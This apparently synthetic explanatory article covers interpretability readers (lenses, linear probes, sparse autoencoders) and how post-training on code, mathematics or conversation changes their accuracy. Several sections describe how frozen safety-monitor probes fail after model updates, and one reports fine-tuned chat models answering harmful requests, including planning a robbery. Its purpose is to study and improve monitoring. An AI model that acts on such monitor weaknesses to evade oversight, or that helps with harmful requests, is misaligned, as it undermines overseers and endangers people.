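# How the domain of post-training affects the legibility of a language model's internal representations

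## What it means for an internal representation to be legible

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Developers usually train it first on a very large body of general text, which produces a base model. They then train the base model further to hold a conversation, write working programs, solve mathematics problems or refuse dangerous requests. All of this later training is called post-training, and its subject matter (conversation, code, mathematics or safety) is the post-training domain. Saved versions of a model that descend from the same base model are called sibling checkpoints.

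A language model turns text into a prediction through long lists of numbers that a person can't interpret by looking at them. Interpretability researchers build tools that turn these numbers into usable statements, such as "this sentence is in French" or "the next word will probably be Paris". A representation is legible to the extent that such a tool, called a reader here, produces correct statements from it. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of one family of readers, points out that researchers variously take a high score as a sign of a good representation, readable information, or extractable information. Legibility concerns only whether a reader can get the information out, so a representation may work well for the model even if no existing reader can interpret it.

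If a team fits a reader to a general model's internal representations and then trains that model on code, the concepts may no longer be readable, or they may still be readable but not with the original reader.

### Activations and the residual stream

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each vector then passes through a stack of layers. A layer computes an update and adds it to what was there:

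xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + Fₗ(xₗ)

Here xₗ is the vector that reaches layer l, and Fₗ is that layer's computation. Within the layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and another part transforms each token's vector separately. The vector for one token at one layer is an activation. It contains hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The running sum that the layers pass along is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and whatever one layer adds stays until another layer removes it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an output matrix U, which has one row per token in the vocabulary. This produces numbers called logits, which the model converts to probabilities that sum to one.

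Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour. A single coordinate therefore need not mean anything, so researchers look for concepts along directions, which are weighted combinations of many coordinates. Two models could also give identical answers to every question while a tool built to read one model's representations fails completely on the other's.

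Most readers of a model's internal representations depend on the idea that concepts lie along directions. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) argues that the transformer architecture favors this arrangement because its parts pass information to one another, and to the output, through linear maps. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the idea more cautiously, as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

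### Lenses

The logit lens is the cheapest reader. It takes an activation from the middle of the model and treats it as if it were the last one:

logits = U · norm(x)

where norm is the rescaling step that the model applies before its output matrix. Suppose a twelve-layer model reads the sequence A B C A B. In the illustration that Barez and colleagues give, the token C might enter the lens's top twenty at layer 6, climb from there, and reach first place at the end. Nobody has to train anything, since the model supplies U.

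In effect the lens sets the updates of all remaining layers to zero. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, explain why this can go wrong. Later layers may add something that is far from zero on average, and the lens leaves it out. The layout of information may also drift with depth, so that U, which fits the last layer's layout, misreads earlier ones. Their tuned lens inserts a learned correction, with a separate matrix A and vector b for each layer:

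logits = U · norm(Ax + b)

Training adjusts A and b to minimize the KL divergence between the lens's distribution over next tokens and the model's own final distribution. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Because the target is the model's output rather than human labels, training does not reward the correction for learning facts that the model lacks. The correction is needed because, according to the software's documentation, *Tuned Lens*, representations "may be rotated, shifted, or stretched from layer to layer". Post-training could also change a single layer's representations in these ways from one checkpoint to the next.

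A tuned lens is biased towards the model's final prediction because it is trained to match it. Barez and colleagues warn that it may therefore show the final answer and hide the intermediate steps. Their survey also covers newer methods for reading activations, including the Jacobian lens, which measures an activation's average effect on later output, and activation verbalisers, which are language models trained to describe an activation in sentences.

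### Linear probes

A linear probe answers a question that the researcher has chosen in advance, for instance whether a request is harmful. The researcher collects texts with and without the property, runs the model on them, and saves the activation at one layer and one token position. A fitting procedure then finds a vector of weights w and a number b for the score

s = w·x + b

in which w·x multiplies each coordinate of the activation by its weight and adds up the products. A positive score means "present". A cruder method skips the fitting and uses the concept direction as w: the mean activation on examples with the property minus the mean on examples without it.

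Accuracy depends on the cut-off between "present" and "absent", but AUC doesn't. AUC is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means the probe has the order backwards. This difference matters when comparing sibling checkpoints. If post-training adds the same vector v to every activation, every score from a linear probe with weights w shifts by w·v. The ranking and the AUC stay the same, but accuracy at the old cut-off can fall to chance, which makes the probe look broken even though it still separates the examples as well as before.

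A probe can also score highly because it is flexible. Barez and colleagues recommend a control task, in which the same kind of probe learns randomly assigned labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real property minus its accuracy on the control task. They also favour simple probes, since a complicated one may itself compute the property from simpler information in the representation.

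Even a simple, selective probe does not show that the model uses the information. The probe may have latched on to something that merely accompanies the property, or later layers may ignore what it found. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) demonstrates the gap with synthetic data: probes recovered a property well above chance from models whose task gave them no reason to keep it. A test of use has to intervene. One method deletes the probe's direction from the activation,

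x′ = x − (x·w / ‖w‖²) w

and then checks whether the model's behaviour changes. A change is evidence that the model relied on something along that direction. No change settles little, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere. A low probe score is weak evidence too: the property may be present in a form that a linear probe cannot pick up.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes need labels. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does without them, and tries to break each activation into a handful of parts from a large learned dictionary. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, set out the standard version. It encodes the activation as

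h = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and decodes the result as

x̂ = W_d h + b_d

The code h is much longer than x, with thousands or tens of thousands of entries, but nearly all of them should be zero for any one token. Each column of W_d is a direction called a feature, and x̂ is the sum of the active features, each multiplied by its strength in h, plus a constant. Training minimises

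‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term penalises an inaccurate copy, the second penalises large total activity, and λ sets their relative weight. A common variant, the TopK SAE, keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero.

An SAE's dictionary has more entries than the activation has dimensions because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. The features have no names, so a person or another language model looks at the texts on which each feature fires most strongly and proposes a description. Post-training can therefore spoil an SAE in two ways. Its copy of the activation may become poor, or the copy may stay good while the features fire on different texts, so that their descriptions no longer hold. Feature drift is any change in when or how strongly existing features fire after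 further training.

The usual measure of the copy is the share of variance unexplained:

average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − x̄‖²

with x̄ the mean activation. Zero is a perfect copy, and 1 is no better than answering with the mean every time. An SAE on an unfamiliar model can do worse than 1. Variance explained is one minus this figure, but definitions differ in a way that matters here. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) computes it from the variance of the error, coordinate by coordinate, and a variance takes no notice of a constant offset. If post-training has shifted every activation by the same amount and the SAE misses the shift, that formula can return a healthy number where the mean-squared version records a failure.

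A second measure asks what the bad copy costs the model. Next-word loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) describes three passes over the same text: one with the original activations, one with the SAE's copies in their place, and one with zeros in their place. Then

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_copy) / (L_zero − L_original)

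If the loss is 3.0 with the original activations, 3.2 with the SAE's copies and 8.0 with zeros, the score is (8.0 − 3.2)/(8.0 − 3.0), or 96%. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) notes that an SAE whose output is always zero scores 0% and a perfect one scores 100%. The score makes an SAE look better than it is, because zeroing a whole layer raises the loss so much that a noticeable rise from the SAE looks small in comparison. Post-training also changes both losses in the denominator, so 96% on a base model can't be compared directly with 93% on its post-trained version. An SAE can also copy activations faithfully without making them intelligible. Karvonen and colleagues observe that an SAE of unlimited width could in theory reproduce every activation with a single active feature and explain nothing.

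### Frozen and refitted readers

Researchers can test a reader on a sibling checkpoint in two ways. For probes, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) call these "frozen" and "refitted" in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. A frozen probe is fitted on one checkpoint and applied unchanged to others, while a refitted probe is fitted again on each checkpoint. The same distinction applies to the other readers.

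Suppose an invented model has activations with only two coordinates, and a probe is fitted to detect threatening letters. On the base model, two threatening letters give (3, 1) and (3, −1), and two friendly ones give (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The concept direction is the difference between the group means, (3, 0) − (−3, 0) = (6, 0), so the probe in effect uses only the first coordinate. It separates the letters perfectly, with an AUC of 1. After the developers train the model on code, the same threatening letters give (1, 3) and (−1, 3), and the friendly ones give (1, −3) and (−1, −3). The frozen probe still uses the first coordinate, which is now 1 and −1 in both groups, so its AUC falls to 0.5. A probe refitted to the new direction, (0, 6), has an AUC of 1 again, because the model has lost no information about threats and only the direction that represents them has changed.

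For any probe the total drop splits into two parts:

AUC(base) − AUC(frozen) = [AUC(base) − AUC(refitted)] + [AUC(refitted) − AUC(frozen)]

The first bracket is lost legibility, which is 0 in the example, and the second is staleness, which is 0.5. On the same checkpoint, the best refitted probe does at least as well as the frozen one, because refitting can always keep the old weights. A probe refitted on too few labelled examples may well do worse. Further training can rotate a concept direction, which mainly hurts the frozen probe, or compress it until it is indistinguishable from noise, which hurts both probes.

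For someone who runs a monitor, staleness is the more dangerous failure because a stale probe keeps producing scores, and the operator can't tell from them that it has stopped tracking the concept. Refitting the probe fixes this but requires labelled examples and computing time at every update. Refitting the same kind of reader does not fix a real loss of legibility.

The distinction between frozen and refitted readers is less clear for the other tools. A logit lens has nothing to refit because it uses the current checkpoint's output matrix. When Belrose and colleagues transfer a tuned lens to a further-trained model, they keep the old corrections but use the new model's output matrix, so the reader is only partly frozen. Retraining an SAE produces a new dictionary, and two SAEs trained on the same model from different random starts may learn different dictionaries. Researchers need to measure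 that variation before they can attribute a difference between dictionaries to post-training.

### Kinds of post-training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-word training on example answers to teach the model to imitate them. It is called distillation when another model, usually a stronger one, wrote those answers. Two other methods use people's choices between pairs of answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model to predict which answer people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the second model and directly raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts a problem and a program checks the result, for example by comparing a sum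 with the known answer or running code against tests.

Real pipelines apply these methods in sequence. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released a family of models with the data and checkpoints from every stage. The Think version of Olmo 3 went through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. Its SFT stage was distillation from two teacher models, using about 2.3 million worked solutions by the count of Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*

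### Why domain is hard to isolate

The post-training method tends to depend on the domain. RLVR needs answers that a program can check, so it suits mathematics and code, while preference training suits conversation and safety, where no such check exists. A public "maths model" and a public "chat model" therefore often differ in method as well as in subject.

Checkpoints post-trained on different domains often also differ in training method and model family. *Coopshift* (2026) lists 21 public checkpoints from seven lineages, each with a base, an SFT and a final version. The final DeepSeekMath checkpoint comes from reinforcement learning, while the final Zephyr checkpoint, which descends from a Mistral base, comes from DPO. If a probe still worked on one and failed on the other, the cause could be the domain, the method or the model family. It can also be unclear which base model a checkpoint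 was trained from. InternLM2 has two releases that look like a base model, and one of them had additional pretraining. A researcher who compares the SFT checkpoint with the wrong one will count that extra training as an effect of SFT.

Differences in starting point and amount of training complicate comparisons even within a single model family. Karouzos and colleagues report that Olmo 3 Instruct, which is meant for direct answers, starts from the reasoning model Olmo 3 Think after its SFT stage and then trains on about 2.2 million further examples. The two are therefore not the parallel branches their names suggest. If a reader fitted to the base model works less well on Instruct than on Think, the cause could be the conversation data or simply the additional training.

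The base model may already have been trained on the domain. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, include 100 billion tokens late in their base model's training to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge, and these tokens deliberately include instructions and reasoning traces. Further mathematics training may change such a model less than it would change one that had seen little mathematics. Formatting can also make test results misleading. Chat models are trained with markers around each turn of a conversation, and those markers alone change the activations, so a probe fitted on plain text may fail on a chat model.

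The Olmo 3 RL-Zero models come closer than most to isolating the effect of domain. Ettinger and colleagues applied RLVR directly to one base model, separately for mathematics, code, precise instruction following and a general mix. The reward still differs between domains, because checking whether a program passes its tests is different from checking a sum, and the same number of training steps may change the weights by different amounts. Karouzos and colleagues also list later mathematics and code versions that were trained for more steps, so mixing the two generations would confound domain with amount of training. A careful comparison would measure how far each model has moved from the base, in its weights or its outputs, and compare the domains at equal distances.

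## What geometry predicts when a model is trained further

Further training changes a model's weights, so the activation for the same token in the same sentence moves. Whether a frozen reader still works depends on the direction of this movement relative to the reader's weights, and on whether the movement shifts both classes together or changes the gap between them; the distance moved is a poor guide. The formulas below have no term for the subject matter of the training, so on this account, training on code or conversation can affect legibility only through the movements it causes.

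### Rotation

Suppose a probe's scores for threatening and friendly letters follow two Gaussian (bell-shaped) curves with the same standard deviation σ, called the spread here, and with means d′σ apart. The number d′ is the class separation in units of spread. If we draw one score from each class, their difference is also Gaussian, with mean d′σ and spread √2·σ. AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

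AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, inverts the formula to turn measured AUCs into separations. An AUC of 0.93 gives d′ = √2 × 1.476, or about 2.09.

Suppose the activations of the two classes form equally sized, round Gaussian clouds, and the probe's weight vector w points from one mean to the other. Suppose also that further training only rotates the line between the means by an angle θ. The distance between the means along w is then multiplied by cos θ, while the spread stays the same because a round cloud is equally wide in every direction. The frozen probe's separation therefore goes from d′ to d′·cos θ.

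| Rotation | Separation left | AUC of the frozen probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.09 | 0.93 |
| 15° | 2.02 | 0.92 |
| 30° | 1.81 | 0.90 |
| 45° | 1.48 | 0.85 |
| 60° | 1.04 | 0.77 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.50 |

A pure rotation of the class means lowers the AUC of the old probe but leaves the representations equally legible, because a refitted probe still reaches 0.93. Small rotations have little effect even on the old probe. The 17° to 35° that Tsatsos measured between base models and their successors would lower its AUC from 0.93 to between 0.92 and 0.89.

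When two classes are far apart, a frozen probe can keep a high AUC even after a large rotation. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) reports separations of roughly 8 to 40 on sentence pairs that differ only in an explicit demographic word. With round clouds and a separation of 8, the frozen probe would still have an AUC above 0.99 after a 60° rotation. An unchanged AUC on such pairs is therefore weak evidence that the representation did not move.

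### Movement that a probe cannot register

A linear probe's score depends only on the part of the activation that lies along the probe's weight vector w, so moving the activation perpendicular to w doesn't change the score. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, extend this to a bank of probes and call the directions that affect none of them the probe-invisible subspace. This subspace is usually very large. Their bank for one Qwen model has 11 probes, and the model's activations have 3,584 dimensions, so the invisible subspace has at least 3,573 dimensions.

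A concept direction can therefore rotate without lowering the frozen probe's AUC. In a simple example, the probe direction is w = (1, 0) and the class means differ by (2.09, 0), with a spread of 1. If further training adds 1.20 to the second coordinate of the difference, the concept direction turns by 30°, but the frozen AUC stays at 0.93 because the first coordinate hasn't changed. A refitted probe would reach 0.96, since the means are now 2.41 apart. The cosine rule still holds, but cos θ is the share of the *new* checkpoint's separation that the frozen probe captures. A researcher can't tell from the angle alone whether the frozen AUC will fall to 0.90 or stay at 0.93.

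Real clouds are seldom round. For Gaussian clouds of any shape, provided both classes share it, Hai and Li use

AUC = Φ( w·Δ / √(2 wᵀΣw) )

where Δ is the difference between the class means and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how widely the activations vary in each direction. The quantity wᵀΣw is the variance of the scores. With elongated clouds, the best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹Δ and need not point along Δ at all, so the angle between two concept directions may not be the angle that the probe suffers. Further training can also change Σ while leaving both means in place.

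### Compression

Further training might instead pull the class means together. If the distance between them shrinks to 0.87 of what it was and the spread stays the same, an AUC of 0.93 falls to 0.90, about the same drop as a 30° rotation causes. Refitting doesn't help this time, because no other direction separates the classes better. But if the spread also shrinks to 0.87 of what it was, the AUC stays at 0.93, and if the spread shrinks to 0.80, the AUC rises to 0.95. Evidence that post-training brought two concepts closer together therefore doesn't by itself show that they became harder to read.

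In this simple picture, comparing frozen and refitted probes separates rotation from compression. Ravulapalli and Chadha trained a model by reinforcement learning on a coding reward. A frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792. By the split introduced earlier, 0.072 of the frozen probe's drop is lost legibility and 0.078 is staleness. They warn, however, that this split does not separate rotation from loss of information.

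When a refitted probe performs worse, some of the information it misses may survive in nonlinear form. In an extreme case, Lee and Kondor hid two values, each +1 or −1, in a 64-dimensional vector and trained probes to detect whether the values were equal. A linear probe scored 0.501, which is chance, and a probe that could also multiply coordinates scored 1.000. Hai and Li describe a less extreme case, in which the classes lie on a curved surface such as a sphere. A linear probe depends on the straight-line distance between the classes through the sphere, which can't exceed the diameter however far apart they lie along the surface.

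Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that retrained probes recovered most of the performance lost after updates that mostly used LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, put the median recovery at 98% over 42 cases. In those cases, the concept's representation had mostly moved rather than faded. Ravulapalli and Chadha's probe recovered only about half of its lost performance, but their study differs from Duan's in training method and probed concepts as well as domain, so the difference can't be attributed to training on code.

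### Shifts and fixed thresholds

Shifting every score by the same amount leaves a linear probe's AUC unchanged but can badly degrade its performance at a fixed alarm threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the benign mean, so that 99% of benign prompts pass. If the harmful mean is 2.09 standard deviations above the benign mean, the AUC is 0.93 and the probe catches 41% of harmful prompts. If further training raises every score by one standard deviation, the probe catches 78% of harmful prompts, but the false alarm rate rises from 1% to 9%. If training instead lowers every score by one standard deviation, false alarms nearly vanish, but the probe catches only 11% of harmful prompts.

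Shire and Kim measured this on pairs of public checkpoints, keeping the probe and its 1% threshold frozen. Between the Mistral-7B base model and its chat version, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUC fell by only 0.0058. Between two successive chat versions of the same model, detection of harmful prompts fell from 74% to 37%, again with almost no change in AUC. False alarms at least doubled in eight of nine comparisons in the first set, most of which compared a base model with its chat version. In the second set, which mostly compared later updates and successive post-training stages, false alarms doubled in two of nine comparisons and fell by more than half in one. Shire and Kim also formatted the prompts differently in the two sets, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the kind of training.

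A constant shift is only part of the story. If the benign scores spread out by half around an unchanged mean, the false-alarm rate goes from 1% to 6%. To test how much this matters, Shire and Kim took the old benign scores and gave them the new mean and the new spread:

new score = μ₁ + (old score − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and spread before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ those after it. This reproduced the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of 63 comparisons, against 73% for the shift alone. In the 22 comparisons where the rate had moved by more than that factor, the full correction succeeded in 17 and the shift alone in 9. Since the correction uses scores from the updated model, it explains the failure and does not forecast it.

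Such failures can occur even when activations move almost perpendicular to the probe's direction. When Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B themselves, the average activation on benign prompts moved a long way, but the cosine between that movement and the probe's direction never exceeded 0.06. Some of these runs still raised the false-alarm rate more than tenfold at their worst layer, because the movement was so large that even a small fraction of it along the probe's direction was enough.

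Because the ranking persists, an operator can repair some of the damage without changing the weights. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), resetting a frozen probe's threshold using only benign prompts raised its mean balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on harmful and benign prompts) from 0.602 to 0.713.

Sparse autoencoders have the same problem with every feature, because ReLU sets each one to zero below a fixed threshold. A shift in the activations that doesn't change a probe's AUC can therefore switch features on or off across the whole dictionary. A few tokens whose activations have extremely large norms can also dominate the average squared error, even when most of the text is unaffected.

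### Which linear readers survive a change of coordinates

Rotation, stretching and shifting are all cases of an affine map, which multiplies every activation by one matrix and adds one vector. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) contains the exact rule for translating a probe. If activations change from x to

x′ = m + A(x − m)

for a fixed vector m and an invertible matrix A, then a probe with weights A⁻ᵀw and a suitably adjusted offset gives every input the same score as before. Whether refitting finds that probe is another matter. Many fitting procedures penalise large weights, and a direction that training has squeezed nearly flat needs very large ones.

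When training changes the activations by a linear map A, the concept direction, which is the difference between the class means, also changes by A. A probe's weights have to change by A⁻ᵀ to keep its outputs the same. The two matrices are equal for a rotation but not for a stretch. Suppose a concept is split equally between two coordinates, each class forms a round cloud, and the AUC is 0.93. If training stretches the second coordinate tenfold, the best refitted probe stays at 0.93, but the recomputed concept direction drops to 0.85 because it now points almost entirely along the second coordinate and uses little of the signal in the first.

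Stretched coordinates distort measured angles too. In one model family, a few very large coordinates dominated Tsatsos's cosines between raw concept directions, so the cosines ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts he held out. He therefore divides both models' activations by the base model's spread in each coordinate before making his main comparison.

Lee and Kondor prove that post-training must act like an affine map in one idealised case. If two models give identical logits on every input, their output matrices have full rank, and their final activations span the whole space, an invertible linear map connects those activations. If the output step also has a constant term, the map may include a shift. Lee and Kondor also show that polynomials up to a fixed degree are the only probe families of limited size that stay intact under every such change of coordinates. Linear probes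 are the simplest useful case. A probe restricted to a few chosen coordinates has no such guarantee.

Post-training is meant to change a model's outputs, so it breaks the main assumption. But Lee and Kondor give an approximate version. If the mean squared distance between the two models' logits is at most ε², some linear map brings their final activations to within a mean squared distance of ε²/σ₀², where σ₀ is a lower bound on how much the second model's output matrix scales any direction. The guarantee weakens as the outputs diverge, and it is weak if the output matrix shrinks some direction nearly to zero. It also covers only the last layer. Lee and Kondor leave open the middle layers, where most probes and sparse autoencoders are used.

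The invariant-subspace theorem of Saurez and colleagues applies to the middle layers. It concerns features that occur in many contexts and that some linear part of the model can recover, such as the output matrix or the matrices through which attention copies information between tokens. If a linear part recovers a feature as w·x, then the activations for two contexts with the same value of the feature can differ only in directions perpendicular to w, so the relevant information lies in the same subspace in every context. The premise that a linear part can recover the feature already contains much of this conclusion. Their experiment is more informative. They trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its linear output step with a nonlinear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. The linear probe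 also succeeded in the runs where the model happened to arrange the numbers in a circle. A linear output step seems to push a model towards linear representations that a nonlinear output step does not require.

Post-training normally keeps the architecture, so this argument supports using linear readers refitted to each sibling checkpoint, whatever the domain. It doesn't support using frozen readers, because the later layers and the direction they read can change together. Saurez and colleagues also exclude features that work through nonlinear steps, such as the computation that determines which tokens attention focuses on, and they don't establish when a subspace narrows to a single direction. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a concept stays readable once the model stops using it. Further training only on code may no longer require the model to pass on whether a letter sounds threatening,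 and nothing in the architecture would then keep that information readable.

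## Controlled experiments that fine-tune one model on different data

To test whether the subject of post-training affects legibility, a researcher would train copies of one model on different subjects, keep everything else the same, and read the same concept in every copy. Few experiments do this. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest one, reported in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They trained eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters separately on five harmless datasets: Alpaca and Dolly (general instructions with answers), Code-Alpaca (programming instructions), GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and MedQA (medical exam questions). These runs all used the same LoRA recipe of 200 steps on 1,600 examples, and each was repeated with three random seeds. For two of the models, they also trained all the weights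 on the three instruction datasets, for a total of 138 trained models.

The starting models had already learned to refuse harmful requests, so this experiment measures the effect of further post-training and compares each result with the chat model rather than the base model. Cao and colleagues fitted a linear probe on the chat model to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then froze it and applied it at two places in the prompt.

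### Five datasets and one recipe

The choice of dataset made almost no difference to the frozen probe's performance at the last token of the request. In all 138 models, the probe's separation d′ was between 0.97 and 1.13 times its original value. Its AUC never fell below 0.998, even in a model that answered 92% of harmful requests after fine-tuning.

The results differ a few tokens later. A chat model's input ends with template tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn, and the model computes the first token of its answer at the last of these. For three of the models, the table shows the share of the separation that the frozen probe kept at this position and, in brackets, the share of harmful requests that the model answered. Each figure is the median of three runs.

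| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the chat model) | 1.00 (1%) | 1.00 (3%) | 1.00 (2%) |
| Alpaca, general instructions | 0.28 (47%) | 0.46 (26%) | 0.60 (16%) |
| Dolly, general instructions | 0.31 (44%) | 0.46 (28%) | 0.72 (19%) |
| Code-Alpaca, programming instructions | 0.28 (38%) | 0.52 (28%) | 0.62 (15%) |
| GSM8K, mathematics problems | 1.00 (0%) | 0.88 (3%) | 0.94 (1%) |
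| MedQA, medical exam questions | 0.90 (1%) | 0.76 (2%) | 0.88 (0%) |

Fine-tuning on programming instructions did about as much damage as fine-tuning on general instructions, while mathematics and medicine did little. For example, Llama-3.1-8B refused to explain how to rob a bank both before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on GSM8K, but after Alpaca it began to plan the robbery. On a scale where the average harmless request scores 0 and the average harmful one scores 1, the frozen probe gave this request 1.02 before fine-tuning, 1.01 after GSM8K and 0.52 after Alpaca.

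Cao and colleagues call Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca instruction-style data, and GSM8K and MedQA task-style data. That distinction fits the results in the table much better than subject does. But the experiments don't cleanly separate style from subject, because they include no mathematics written as instructions and no code written as exam problems. The probe may have kept working after fine-tuning on mathematics because of the subject, or because a word problem with a worked solution looks nothing like a request for help with a robbery.

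The order of the subjects also varies across models. MedQA reduced the probe's performance more than GSM8K did in all three models above, but less in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model that Cao and colleagues tested separately. In OLMo-2-13B, GSM8K was the most damaging dataset. The frozen probe kept only 0.20 to 0.23 of its separation, and the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by 23 to 35 points. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on GSM8K substantially weakened the safety of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which conflicts directly with Cao and colleagues' runs, where the same model kept refusing. The dataset and the broad method were the same, so the difference must come from the details of the training recipe or from how each team measured safety.

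### Staleness, compression and the position of the probe

Cao and colleagues also refitted the probe on every trained model. In the 84 models whose rate of answering harmful requests had risen by at least ten points, the frozen probe kept a median of 0.38 of the original separation at the last template token, and the refitted probe kept 0.67. A little under half of the loss therefore came from the frozen probe being out of date, and a new linear probe did not recover the rest. In the other models, the medians were 0.87 for the frozen probe and 0.95 for the refitted one.

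After further training, the gap between the probe's mean scores for harmful and harmless requests shrank to a median of 0.53 of its original size, and the spread grew by a factor of 1.30 because some harmful requests moved much further than others. AUC stayed at 0.981 or above because the classes had been so far apart to begin with, but the old threshold now missed a median of 39% of harmful requests. Part of the initial gap is an artefact of taking the harmful and harmless requests from different collections. On requests from collections that the probe had never seen, its AUC against ordinary requests was only 0.83 to 0.96 before any further training. The separation at the last token of these requests also fell, to a median of 0.84 in the models that had become less likely to refuse.

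Some of the damage at the last template token is not specific to harm. As a control, Cao and colleagues froze a probe for whether a request is longer than usual. It kept 0.99 of its separation at the request but only 0.58 at the last template token in the models that refused less, and 0.72 in the rest. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to produce particular answers, and the model computes the start of each answer at this token, so training can affect any probe placed there, whatever it detects. Most of the experiments below read only the last token of the prompt, so their results may overstate how much training changes a concept's representation elsewhere.

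In the runs that ended with weaker refusal, the frozen probe's median separation at the last template token had already fallen to 0.50 after 25 of the 200 steps (200 examples), close to its final value of 0.45. Harmful compliance changed more slowly and had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points by then. In the runs that kept refusing, the separation settled at about 0.84, so it is not obvious that longer training on mathematics would have had the same effect as training on Alpaca, at least within this range.

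### Mathematics and code under three training methods

Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, varied both the subject and the method. They trained each of four instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on MATH, a set of competition problems, or TACO, a set of programming tasks. TACO presents code as problems to solve, a type of data that Cao and colleagues' grid lacks.

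One of the methods was ordinary SFT on reference solutions. Another was SFT with a penalty for moving away from the original model:

loss = SFT loss + β · KL(new model ‖ original model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The remaining method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of RLVR. The model writes 16 answers to a problem, a program scores them, and each answer receives an advantage

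A = (R − μ) / σ

in which R is its score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 scores. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If every answer earns the same score, there is nothing to reinforce. GRPO also trains on text that the model itself wrote, whereas SFT pulls the model towards solutions in somebody else's style.

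To look inside the models, Elcock and colleagues computed concept directions for refusal, sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts), stereotypes, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), self-awareness, power-seeking, and coordination with other AI systems. They recorded activations at the last input token, chose for each concept the layer that separated its examples best, and calculated

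distance ratio = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ after training ÷ ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ before training

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the mean activations on examples with and without the property. A ratio below 1 means that training brought the two means closer together.

SFT compressed several of the directions, especially those for refusal and power-seeking, but left those for stereotypes and coordination comparatively stable. RLVR kept the ratios close to 1. The penalised version of SFT fell in between. When Qwen2.5-3B was trained on MATH, the refusal ratio was 0.87 at β = 0.05 and rose to 0.92 under stronger penalties. Behaviour also changed more under SFT than under RLVR. Averaged over the two subjects, the mean change in alignment scores was 4.96 percentage points for SFT and 1.53 for RLVR.

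Elcock and colleagues do not compare mathematics with code on the distance ratios, and they average their main behavioural results over the two. A comparison would be hard to interpret because the training setups also differed. SFT on MATH ran for 351 steps (three passes through the data) at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, while SFT on TACO ran for 420 steps (ten passes) at half that rate. Each combination of model, method and dataset also had only one run, so differences could come from the random seed. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, which used three seeds, the share of harmful requests that a model answered differed by up to 26 percentage points between seeds of the same model and dataset.

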